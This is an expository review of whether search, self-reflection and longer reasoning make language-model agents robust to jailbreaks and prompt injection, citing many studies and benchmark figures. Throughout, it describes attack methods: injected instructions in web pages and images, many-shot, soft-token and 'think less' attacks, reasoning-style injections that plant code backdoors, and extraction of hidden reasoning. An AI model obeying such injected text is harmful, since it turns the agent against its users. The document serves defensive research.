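### Learning from failed attempts

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applies self-reflection to agents that can try a task several times. A language model, the actor, attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a language model is called separately to write a short explanation of what went wrong, and the actor reads it before trying again. The actor's memory holds at most three explanations.

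In one household simulation, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug but failed to use the lamp. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1, so on the second attempt it went there first and succeeded. The agent solved 130 of 134 such tasks within 12 trials. Its evaluator was a hand-written rule that stopped an attempt when the agent kept repeating itself or took more than 30 actions.

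In some of the experiments, the agent got information it wouldn't have in normal use. On a set of 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, the agent was told whether each answer was right. It retried only the questions it had got wrong, so its score could hardly fall. In a version of the test that also supplied the relevant text, GPT-4's score rose from 68 to 80.

For programming tasks, the agent wrote its own tests and ran them. Shinn and colleagues checked which parts of the method mattered on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

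| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so this is weak evidence. But the researchers plausibly suggest that without tests, the agent couldn't tell whether its program was already correct, so it kept editing and sometimes broke it.

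The agent's own tests can also be wrong. On one Python benchmark, 16% of the programs that passed them were incorrect, and Reflexion scored slightly lower than GPT-4 alone (77% against 80%). On another, only 1.4% were incorrect, and Reflexion raised the score from 80% to 91%. On an online shopping benchmark, the agent showed no improvement after four trials, and its reflections weren't helpful.

These experiments dealt with ordinary mistakes, not attacks. Developers still use the design. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), for example, adds Reflexion to agents that operate household devices.

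### Searching over thoughts and web pages

Tree of Thoughts (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) searches over steps of reasoning instead of moves in a game. The model proposes several possible next steps, rates each partial solution, drops the poor ones and continues from the best. If it gets stuck, it can go back to an earlier step.

One of the test tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player makes 24 from four numbers. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might first propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13, or 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the model rates each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The second set is impossible, but the first leads to a solution, since 13 − 9 = 4 and 4 × 6 = 24.

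If the model wrongly rates 6, 9 and 13 as impossible, the search drops that branch and may never return to it. Under the PUCT rule in Go, a move with a poor rating still gets an occasional visit. Yao and colleagues found large improvements on the Game of 24, creative writing and small crosswords, but *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) points out that their method needs a lot of computation for each answer.

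*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) applies search to agents that use websites. The agent considers up to five actions on each page, looks up to five steps ahead, and explores at most 20 states in total. The search uses a value function to choose which branch to explore next. To compute the value, a language model judges from the user's request, screenshots and the actions so far whether the agent has reached the goal, and the search averages the answers from 20 separate lines of reasoning. *ExACT* (2024) also tries a value function in which several model instances debate.

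### What search in Go has that these methods lack

KataGo also uses one network both to propose moves and to judge positions, but its search can correct those judgements from the rules whenever a line of play reaches a capture or the end of the game. A web agent can load the next page to see what its click did, but it can usually rely only on a model to judge whether the result is what the user wanted.

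| Method | Options it compares | Source of the judgement | Check against the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS in KataGo | Moves | Value head trained on game results | Yes, when a line reaches the end of the game |
| Constitutional AI critique | Successive drafts | The same model | None |
| Reflexion | Whole attempts | Tests, a rule, the benchmark or a model | Depends on the evaluator |
| Tree of Thoughts | Partial solutions | The same model | Only if the final answer is checkable |
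| Tree search on websites | Actions | A prompted model | Usually none before the agent acts |

Averaging 20 lines of reasoning can't remove an error they all share, just as averaging doesn't correct KataGo's misjudgement of rings. Enough search in Go would eventually reach the capture, but more search on a website may never reach anything that corrects the model's judgement.

An attacker also has more options against a language-model agent than against KataGo. KataGo's opponent can only place stones or pass, and KataGo always sees the true board. Someone who writes a product description that the agent reads can include false statements, or instructions to the model that judges the agent's actions.

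### When models can correct themselves

Suppose a model answers a fraction $a$ of questions correctly. It then reviews every answer, repairing a wrong one with probability $f$ and spoiling a right one with probability $s$. Its new accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)f - as,$$

so the review helps only if $f/s > a/(1-a)$. A model that is right 80% of the time has to be more than four times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Outside feedback helps with both: a failed test shows the model which answers to change, and a passed test tells it to leave the answer alone.

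*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that, without external feedback, models struggled to correct their own reasoning and sometimes did worse after trying.

More recent evidence is more favourable. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' written reasoning and let the models continue. A range of open-weight models corrected the errors, either explicitly or by continuing with the right reasoning without mentioning the error. Even models without special training in long reasoning could do this.

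The two findings are compatible. A model may notice an inserted error because it looks out of place, but miss its own mistake because it repeats the same misunderstanding during the review. The task probably matters too. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that it makes more sense to ask where self-correction works than whether it works in general, since models can check some answers against explicit constraints. Checking that a solution to the Game of 24 uses each number once is much easier than checking whether a web page has misled the agent, because the web page may offer no explicit constraint.

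### Search as a defence against jailbreaks

Several methods use search to make a model's answers safer. Researchers usually test them against jailbreaks, which are prompts or other tricks that get a model to produce content its training should prevent.

An early example is RAIN, by Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), which applies a search much like AlphaGo Zero's to text, with short continuations of the answer in place of moves. The model itself evaluates whether the text so far is harmful, and the resulting score, between −1 and 1, replaces the output of a value head. After enough visits, the model commits to the most-visited continuation and moves on to the next part of the answer.

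The table shows the results on a set of sensitive questions, with GPT-4 as the judge of harmlessness. It also gives the accuracy of each model's judgements about harm, and the results of best-of-$N$ with 500 answers and the model itself as the judge:

| Model | Accuracy of self-evaluation | Harmless answers, no search | Best of 500 | RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
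| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

RAIN helped most when the model could recognise harm. The 7B models judged harm barely better than chance and gained about 5 points, while the 30B model gained about 15. For the larger models, RAIN took roughly four times as long as ordinary generation.

Li and colleagues also tested RAIN against an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. RAIN cut the attack success rate from 94% to 19% on the largest model tested, Vicuna 33B, but only from 86% to 72% on the smallest, Vicuna 7B. The attack targeted the models' ordinary generation, not RAIN's self-evaluation, and the researchers say they make no claim about adaptive attacks.

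Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, used MCTS mainly to produce training data. Their model searches over steps of reasoning and rates the final answers for helpfulness $H$ and safety $S$, both between −1 and 1. The search combines the two ratings into

$$R = SH + 2S.$$

A fully safe answer ($S = 1$) scores between 1 and 3, and more helpful ones score higher. A fully unsafe answer ($S = -1$) scores between −1 and −3, and more helpful ones score lower, since detailed help with a harmful request is worse than vague help. The researchers trained the model to prefer the steps that scored well, and repeated the process three times. They also used the search trees to train a reward model, which can guide a further search when the model answers users.

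On StrongReject, a jailbreak benchmark with a top score of 1, training raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.41 to 0.88. Adding beam search, which keeps the most promising partial answers at each step of inference, raised it to 0.94. Most of the improvement therefore came from training. The benchmark used established jailbreak methods and did not include attacks designed to fool the reward model that guides the search.

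Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saffron-1*, argue that ordinary tree search is a poor way to spend computation on safety. They tested an attack that makes the model's answer begin with a few words of compliance. The defences all used about the same amount of computation, and a small safety classifier, Llama Guard, scored the candidate answers:

| Defence | Attack success rate, first benchmark | Attack success rate, second benchmark |
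|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| MCTS | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-$N$ | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

Tree search did worse than best-of-$N$, which generates several complete answers and picks the safest. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the computation spent on judging, since best-of-$N$ calls the classifier once per answer, while tree search calls it for every branch it considers. In one test, doubling the number of branches in beam search cut the attack success rate from 78% to 56% but used 2.6 times as much computation.

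SAFFRON-1 trains the classifier to score every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a single call. The new classifier can give arbitrary scores to tokens that never appeared in its training data, so SAFFRON-1 excludes those tokens. Otherwise the search might favour a token just because the classifier scores it too highly.

The criticism is about efficiency and doesn't show that tree search is always worse than sampling. RAIN beat the best of 500 samples with far less computation. One possible reason for the difference is that Qiu and colleagues' model had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so a handful of samples would often include a refusal. The LLaMA models in the RAIN comparison had no such training.

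More search made SAFFRON-1 safer. The attack success rate on the first benchmark fell from 83% with a search width of 1 to 34% with a width of 64. But the test covered only the first 32 tokens of each answer, and it used a fixed attack. An adaptive attacker would look for harmful answers that the classifier rates as safe. Similarly, the hardened KataGo networks did well against the old adversaries but not against newly trained ones.

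Qiu and colleagues note that their defence suits only models whose weights are private. Anyone who can run the model on their own computer can switch the search off.

### Tracing an attack through a web agent

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an attacker can also mislead the component that does the checking. They built 200 adversarial tasks on VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shopping site, a classified-ads site and a forum. In each task, a user gives the agent a goal and an attacker tries to make it do something else. Some attacks misrepresent an item's properties, such as its price or colour. Others try to change the agent's actions, for example by making it put a particular product in the basket.

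The attacker is another user of the site and can change only their own content. In the main experiments, the attacker makes barely visible changes to one picture that takes up less than 5% of the page. The researchers chose tasks that a good agent could complete without an attack, and started the agent on the page with the altered picture so that the agent would always see it.

They describe an agent as a graph. Each component is a node, and an edge carries its output to the next component. Let $A(c)$ be the highest attack success rate that an output $c$ could cause if the attacker interfered with nothing further along. The weight of an edge $e$ is the average of this over the outputs it carries:

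$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_e}[A(c)].$$

Suppose 80% of the picture descriptions that reach an agent's main model would lead it to the attacker's goal if followed, and the model follows half of those. The weight then falls from 0.8 before the model to 0.4 after it, so the model has blocked half of the attack. A component that reads altered content directly can instead add to the attack.

The basic agent used GPT-4o to choose actions and a small open model to describe pictures. The attack corrupted 92% of the descriptions, but GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in only 31% of tasks. The researchers then added either a Reflexion-style evaluator or a tree search with a value function. To simulate a component that the attacker couldn't reach, they gave it the correct description of the picture:

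| Agent | Added component clean | Added component also attacked | Only the added component attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion with an evaluator | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Tree search with a value function | 26% | 38% | 8% |

Both components made the agent safer than the 31% baseline when they were clean, but less safe than the baseline when the attacker could mislead them too.

The edge weights show why the evaluator didn't help more. The agent's first attempt achieved the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks. The clean evaluator accepted these attempts in 18% of all tasks and rejected them in 13%. After a rejection, the agent tried again with the same corrupted description, and the second attempts achieved the attacker's goal in another 7% of tasks. Detecting a bad attempt is therefore not enough if the agent has to retry with the same misleading information.

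When the attacker also misled the evaluator, the evaluator accepted bad attempts in 21% of tasks. It also rejected some good attempts and, in 6% of tasks, wrote reflections that pointed the agent towards the attacker's goal. Second attempts accounted for the remaining 15 points of the 36% total. At least 5 of those points came from tasks where the agent had resisted the attack the first time.

Tree search failed in a similar way. The main model proposed several actions, including some it would rarely have chosen by itself, and the misled value function could give a harmful one the highest score. This explains how the attack succeeded in 8% of tasks even when the main model received only correct descriptions. In the Go experiments, by contrast, larger searches consistently made the attack harder.

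The increases from 31% to 36% and 38% are fairly small, about 10 and 14 tasks if each figure covers all 200. The 8% results are stronger evidence that the added components create a new weakness, because the main model wasn't under attack.

The Reflexion agent also had only two attempts, and the tree search compared only three actions, one step ahead, so the study doesn't show what a deeper search would do. A deeper search might detect more bad consequences, but it would also give a misled value function more actions to score. The models date from 2024, so the exact percentages may not apply to current agents. The attacks were adapted from existing methods, and a stronger attacker might have done better.

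The choice of main model affected the attack's success rate more than the added checks did. The attack succeeded in 67% of tasks with GPT-4V, an older model, and in 31% with GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues guess that GPT-4o had learned to prioritize trusted instructions over text from other sources.

Among explicit defences against the attack on the picture descriptions, warning GPT-4o about malicious instructions didn't help, and paraphrasing the untrusted text reduced the attack success rate only to 27.5%. The rate fell close to zero with a consistency check, in which GPT-4o looked at each picture separately, wrote its own description and replaced any supplied description that disagreed with it.

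This check helps because GPT-4o's description doesn't depend on the small model that the attacker has fooled. But it needs an extra call for every picture, and 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures. An attacker can also target the check itself. The researchers corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's descriptions by altering the pictures in a different way, so an attack adapted to this defence could succeed in up to 38% of tasks.

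## Longer reasoning as a defence in language models

The web agents in the previous section relied on an added evaluator or tree search to check their choices. A reasoning model can do some of that checking itself. Before it answers, it writes a long chain of reasoning in which it can reread the request, try an approach and abandon it. Many of these models have a reasoning-effort setting, so researchers can vary only how much a model reasons and see whether attacks succeed less often.

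### OpenAI's experiments with o1

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested longer reasoning as a defence on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They didn't train the models to resist the attacks, and they added no defensive prompts except in the image experiments. They measured how each attack's success rate changed as the model reasoned more and as the attacker put in more effort.

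If longer reasoning works as a defence, it has some advantages over adversarial training. Developers don't have to guess which attacks to train on, and they can use more reasoning when the stakes are high. Extra reasoning also improves ordinary answers. It wasn't obvious that this defence would work, because making models larger had done little for their robustness.

The cleanest tests used mathematics problems, because the model's answer shows unambiguously whether an attack has succeeded. Each prompt contains an instruction to ignore everything between two markers, followed by a problem. The attacker can write anything between the markers, and tries to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

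The researchers tried several kinds of attack on these problems:

- A many-shot attack fills the space with examples in which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The attacker's effort is the length of the text.
- An attacking language model makes up to 25 attempts and learns from each failure.
- A soft-token attack needs access to the model's weights. Instead of writing words, the attacker directly optimises the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Ordinary users can't do this, but it gives an idea of how bad an attack could get.

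For a many-shot attack of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. Longer attacks succeeded more often, so longer attacks and more reasoning partly offset each other. In a few cases, the success rate rose before it fell, apparently because with very little reasoning the model couldn't follow the attacker's pattern well enough to multiply its answer by seven.

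Reasoning also helped against soft tokens in nearly every task. But an attacker who used enough soft tokens still often succeeded at every level of reasoning tested, even when the researchers limited how extreme the tokens' numerical values could be.

Zaremba and colleagues also tested prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads during a task. The model received a question and a web page containing the answer, and the attacker added instructions to the page telling the model to output a particular word. With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. The attacker didn't change the facts on the page, so this test didn't cover false information like the altered product pictures that misled the web agents.

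### Requests with unclear rules

The defence worked much less well against requests for help with something harmful. The attacking language model succeeded within a few attempts, however much the target reasoned. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, so that the new request was for information that also had legitimate uses.

The researchers think many of these successes reflect a mismatch between the model's policy and the automatic grader, which compared the answer with the original harmful request. In one example, someone asked how people had plagiarised academic work undetected in the past, and the model described common types of plagiarism. The grader counted this as a violation, but the researchers found nothing illegal in the answer.

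This explanation is plausible but not entirely reassuring, because an attacker can use helpful information whether or not the policy technically allowed the model to give it. If the policy leaves open what the model should refuse, more reasoning can't settle the question.

More reasoning helped models resist fixed jailbreaks, but it did little against an attacker who could keep rephrasing the request. The researchers combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 prompts that violated OpenAI's policies, and scored the models on the worst tenth of their answers to each prompt. The scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

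### Forty human attackers

Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to get prohibited content from o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. The red-teamers didn't know which level they faced, and the levels came in random order. They kept going until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels, which gave 80 transferred attacks per level:

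| Reasoning level | Transferred attacks that succeeded | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The average number of attempts roughly doubled between the lowest and highest levels, but it didn't rise steadily. If every attempt at a level has the same chance of success, 20 successes per level give each average a standard error of about a fifth of its value. The difference between 11.0 and 22.6 is therefore probably real, but the difference between 15.9 and 22.6 could easily be due to chance. The transferred attacks show a clear improvement up to the third level and almost none after that.

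Having to make twice as many attempts is a fairly small obstacle. Even at the highest level, about 1 attempt in 23 succeeded, and all 40 people worked by hand.

### Four conditions for safe behaviour

Zaremba and colleagues list four things a model needs in order to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate the parts of its input, so that it doesn't mistake data for instructions or a low-priority instruction for a high-priority one.
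2. Rules exist that cover what the model may do and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows those rules.
4. It can apply them to a particular case, including cases unlike anything in its training.

They argue that reasoning helps with the fourth, but only partly. They compare the model to a judge. More time to think makes a judge more reliable, but it doesn't provide the law or close its loopholes.

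Later evidence fits this account quite well. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes an attack that splits a harmful request into fragments and scatters them, so that the aim becomes clear only when the model puts them together. One breakdown of the responses shows how the failures changed with reasoning effort:

| Effort | Average reasoning length (characters) | Safe | Didn't recognise the harm | Warned but complied |
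|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, the model usually pieced together the disguised request without recognising that it was harmful, and so failed to apply a rule it knew. Most of these failures disappeared at medium effort, but doubling the reasoning again helped much less.

The first condition is harder to meet if the attacker's text looks like the model's own reasoning. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) tested this on current open-weight models working as agents in a simulated computer network. Instructions written in the style of the target's reasoning succeeded in up to 50% of attempts at goals such as planting a backdoor in a code repository. Instructions with the same goals but written in an ordinary user's voice never worked.

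The paper describes the obvious defence, removing the special markers that models use to label their reasoning, as unreliable because whether the markers matter depends on the model. More reasoning may not help much here either, because the model would build on thoughts that it wrongly treats as its own.

### Attacks that shorten or misdirect reasoning

If reasoning protects a model, an attacker can try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that does this and call the method a "think less" attack. Combined with a many-shot attack, it worked well on o1-mini and much less well on o1-preview, though other prompts might have worked better on o1-preview. A developer can monitor for the attack because an unusually short chain of reasoning is easy to detect.

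An attacker can also try to get the model to reason at length about the wrong thing, which Zaremba and colleagues call "nerd sniping". At each requested level of reasoning, they compared the 5% of cases where the model reasoned the most with cases where it reasoned a typical amount. Attacks succeeded more often in the top 5% at every level except the lowest.

This comparison means that a long chain of reasoning isn't a sign that the model is safe, but it doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the failures. Some attacks may be more confusing, which would make the model both reason longer and fail more often. The attacking language model also discovered some distractions of this kind without help.

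*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) describes an attack that uses very long reasoning, about six minutes in one example. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 94% of the time with OpenAI's o4-mini and 100% with xAI's Grok 3 Mini. In a smaller test of 50 requests on GPT-5-mini, it succeeded 76% of the time at low reasoning effort and 68% at high effort. The difference is only four requests and could easily be chance. The attack also succeeded less often at "minimal" effort than at low effort, so more reasoning did not steadily improve resistance to the attack.

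*Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports a similar lack of benefit for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. Two of the paper's three jailbreak methods succeeded more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The third was weaker, but its success rate also barely changed with effort. One of the two stronger methods takes over the model's reasoning, so it isn't surprising that more reasoning didn't help against it.

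### When the attacker can reach the reasoning

OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 models from users. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, examined what happens without that protection. They tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, giving them reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its budget, they cut off its reasoning and prompted it for a final answer. If it began to end its reasoning early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going.

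When the researchers looked only at final answers, they found much the same pattern as OpenAI had. The table gives the approximate share of attacks that a model resisted at the smallest and largest budgets:

| Attack | Model | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Extracting a secret from the model's instructions | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |

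In the prompt-injection test, the model was explicitly told not to follow any instructions that appeared in the data, so it had a clear rule to apply. Wu and colleagues suggest, as Zaremba and colleagues had, that harmful requests are more ambiguous.

The trend reversed when an attack counted as successful if the unwanted content appeared anywhere in the reasoning. For a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek R1 series, resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. Its resistance to extraction fell by roughly 60 points, and the models' resistance to harmful requests typically fell by 20 to 40.

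A simple probability argument explains why. Suppose each token has a probability $p$ of revealing something the attacker wants, whatever came before. The probability that at least one of $L$ tokens does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^L.$$

With $p = 0.0001$, this is about 1% for 100 tokens, 10% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000. If the attacker can read the reasoning, one slip is enough, and a safe final answer doesn't undo it.

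The exact curve depends on the risk staying constant from step to step. If a model's reasoning has firmly settled on keeping a secret, the model might become less likely to reveal it with each further step. But the chance that the chain of reasoning contains a slip somewhere can never fall as the chain gets longer.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret key in visible reasoning is a leak, and harmful instructions there may be as useful as in the answer. An attacker who injects instructions usually wants to change what the model does, so Wu and colleagues consider the very large drop for prompt injection less worrying in practice.

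Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. Some models can use tools while they reason, so a bad step may have consequences even if nobody reads it. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call outside software while reasoning. One model's resistance to attacks meant to trigger unsafe calls fell from 100% with 100 tokens of reasoning to about 87% with 8,000. This result is only suggestive, because the models had no real tools and 100 tokens leave little room to call anything.

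Attackers may also be able to extract hidden reasoning. Wu and colleagues report that participants in a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. The success rate per attempt was low, but a persistent attacker may need only one success.

### Does the model have to be robust already?

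Even when the reasoning is hidden from attackers, it may start from a misreading of the input. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on images that an attacker had altered slightly to cause misclassification. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the maximum amount of reasoning reduced the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. The paper proposes the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) as an explanation. Under this hypothesis, extra computation helps more when the elements of the attacked input are closer to what the model saw in training, so a model that already has some robustness should gain more from reasoning.

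The main tests used three related models that answer questions about images. One had no adversarial training, one had a light version applied to the part that processes images, and one had it throughout training.

In one experiment, an attacker with access to the weights repeatedly adjusted an image until the model gave a wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. The defence was a sentence describing the object correctly, with an instruction to trust the text over the image. The table gives the average number of adjustments the attacker needed, with a very large limit on how much the image could change:

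| Adversarial training | No defence | Description given once | Description given five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Throughout | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The most robust model gained by far the most, as the hypothesis predicts. With the permitted changes cut to a quarter of the size, the lightly trained model gained more too, going from 18.8 adjustments to 27.2. But this is an odd test of inference-time compute, because the models read a longer prompt and didn't reason. Most of the improvement also came from giving the description once, and the gain from repeating it was small compared with the uncertainty in the averages.

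Another experiment is closer to ordinary reasoning. The models classified 200 images, both in their original form and after an attack designed for other models, with and without writing out their thoughts first:

| Model | Adversarial training | Gain from reasoning, original images | Gain from reasoning, attacked images | Accuracy on attacked images with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 12.5 points | 6.5 points | 44.5% |
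| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 9.5 | 9.5 | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Throughout | 10.5 | 11.0 | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 5.0 | 0.5 | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 10.5 | 5.0 | 18.0% |

(The last two models had to choose from 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their accuracy isn't comparable with the others'.)

McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the two adversarially trained models gained significantly from reasoning on attacked images. That result depends on a strict significance threshold, and with 200 images a gain of 6.5 points is hard to distinguish from one of 9.5. A more convincing result is that the attack cut the benefit of reasoning by about five points in all three models without adversarial training, and in neither of the models with it.

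They also took InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length, and made only its image-processing part more robust. Thousands of tokens of reasoning then considerably improved its accuracy on attacked images, while the original model gained little. In one example, the task was to identify a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The more robust version mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original mentioned it four times, concluded there wasn't one, and answered incorrectly.

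Reasoning helps little if the model's perception is badly wrong. When the researchers attacked a picture of a waterbird, the model without adversarial training described it as a person swimming. They gave that description to a separate reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which couldn't recover the right answer at either of two reasoning budgets. The web agents had a similar problem when they retried a task with the same corrupted description of a picture.

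The hypothesis may not hold everywhere. Some versions of InternVL with stronger adversarial training gained little from reasoning, perhaps because training had already provided most of the possible improvement. The hardened KataGo networks didn't clearly gain more from each doubling of search than the original network did, at least against the attacks that kept working. Adversarial training and extra computation can work well together, but the evidence that one reliably makes the other more effective comes mainly from fairly small image models.

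### Measurements from 2026

Developers now publish some comparisons for models that people actually use as agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes prompt-injection tests of two other recent models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with reasoning ("thinking") switched on and off. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that learns from earlier attempts. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. These are the success rates per attempt without additional safeguards:

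| Test | Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 3.61% |
| Coding, older attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 84.94% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 3.57% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4.86% |

Thinking lowered the attack success rate in four of the six comparisons and raised it in the other two. The coding results for Opus 5 are hard to interpret because a safety filter passes some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which handled 57% of requests in the test with the older attacker. Sonnet 5 had no fallback in that test, but the attacker had few successes against it, about 24 versus 12 in 8,000 attempts.

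The clearest benefit was for Sonnet 5 against the stronger attacker, where thinking halved the attack success rate. The attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios with thinking on, compared with all 40 with it off.

Older figures of this kind may be unreliable. Gray Swan found that its tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking", reported in previous system cards, had run with thinking on because the default setting had changed.

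Opus 4.8 showed a small difference in the opposite direction. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, with safeguards on, attacks on it in a web browser succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking on and never in 129 environments with thinking off. With thinking on but no safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time, so the safeguards mattered far more than the thinking.

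According to the same article, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports prompt injection results only for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. These results are weak evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker who adapts.

An independent test has since measured OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6-Terra at three levels of effort. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacking language model against a series of increasingly strong targets, much like the curriculum for the cyclic adversary in Go. On a set of agent tasks called AgentDyn, it had these overall success rates:

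| Reasoning effort | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

More reasoning helped only slightly, and on tasks involving the code-hosting site GitHub, the attacker's single-attempt success rate was highest at high reasoning effort. On a second benchmark, the largest reported improvement was on tasks in the messaging service Slack, where the single-attempt success rate fell from 63.1% to 51.4%. With ten attempts, the attacker still succeeded 91.4% of the time at high effort.

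The researchers didn't retrain the attacker for each setting, so these figures may overstate the benefit of high effort. An attacker trained against high effort might succeed as often there as at lower effort, or more often.

More capable models aren't consistently harder to attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% for GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of the three.

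### Public competitions and persistent attackers

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into leading models. It worked with several developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to turn the results into a benchmark of 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. The attacks chosen had worked on several models. Anthropic reports results on it only for models the competitors hadn't targeted.

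All the models in this comparison used extended thinking. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 1.0% against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. The lowest figure for another developer's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These large differences must have causes other than the use of extended thinking, such as training and the filters around the model.

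These are fixed attacks, and a low success rate for them can be misleading. A single attack from the benchmark succeeded against Opus 5 0.4% of the time, whereas the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts with thinking on. The two tests used different scenarios, and Anthropic considers Shade's advantages unrealistic because Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios it attacked. But the hardened KataGo networks showed a similar gap between old and new attacks.

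Repeated attempts can also raise an attack's success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking on, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. The type of task can therefore matter far more than the reasoning setting usually does.

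Anthropic also tested a check that looks for injected instructions in whatever the agent reads, before the agent acts on it. With thinking on, this check cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. It helped much less against Sonnet 5, lowering the rate from 40.30% to 37.51% with thinking off and from 19.47% to 15.76% with thinking on. Thinking was the more useful defence for Sonnet 5, while the check was more useful for Opus 5, so a developer would have to test both on each new model.
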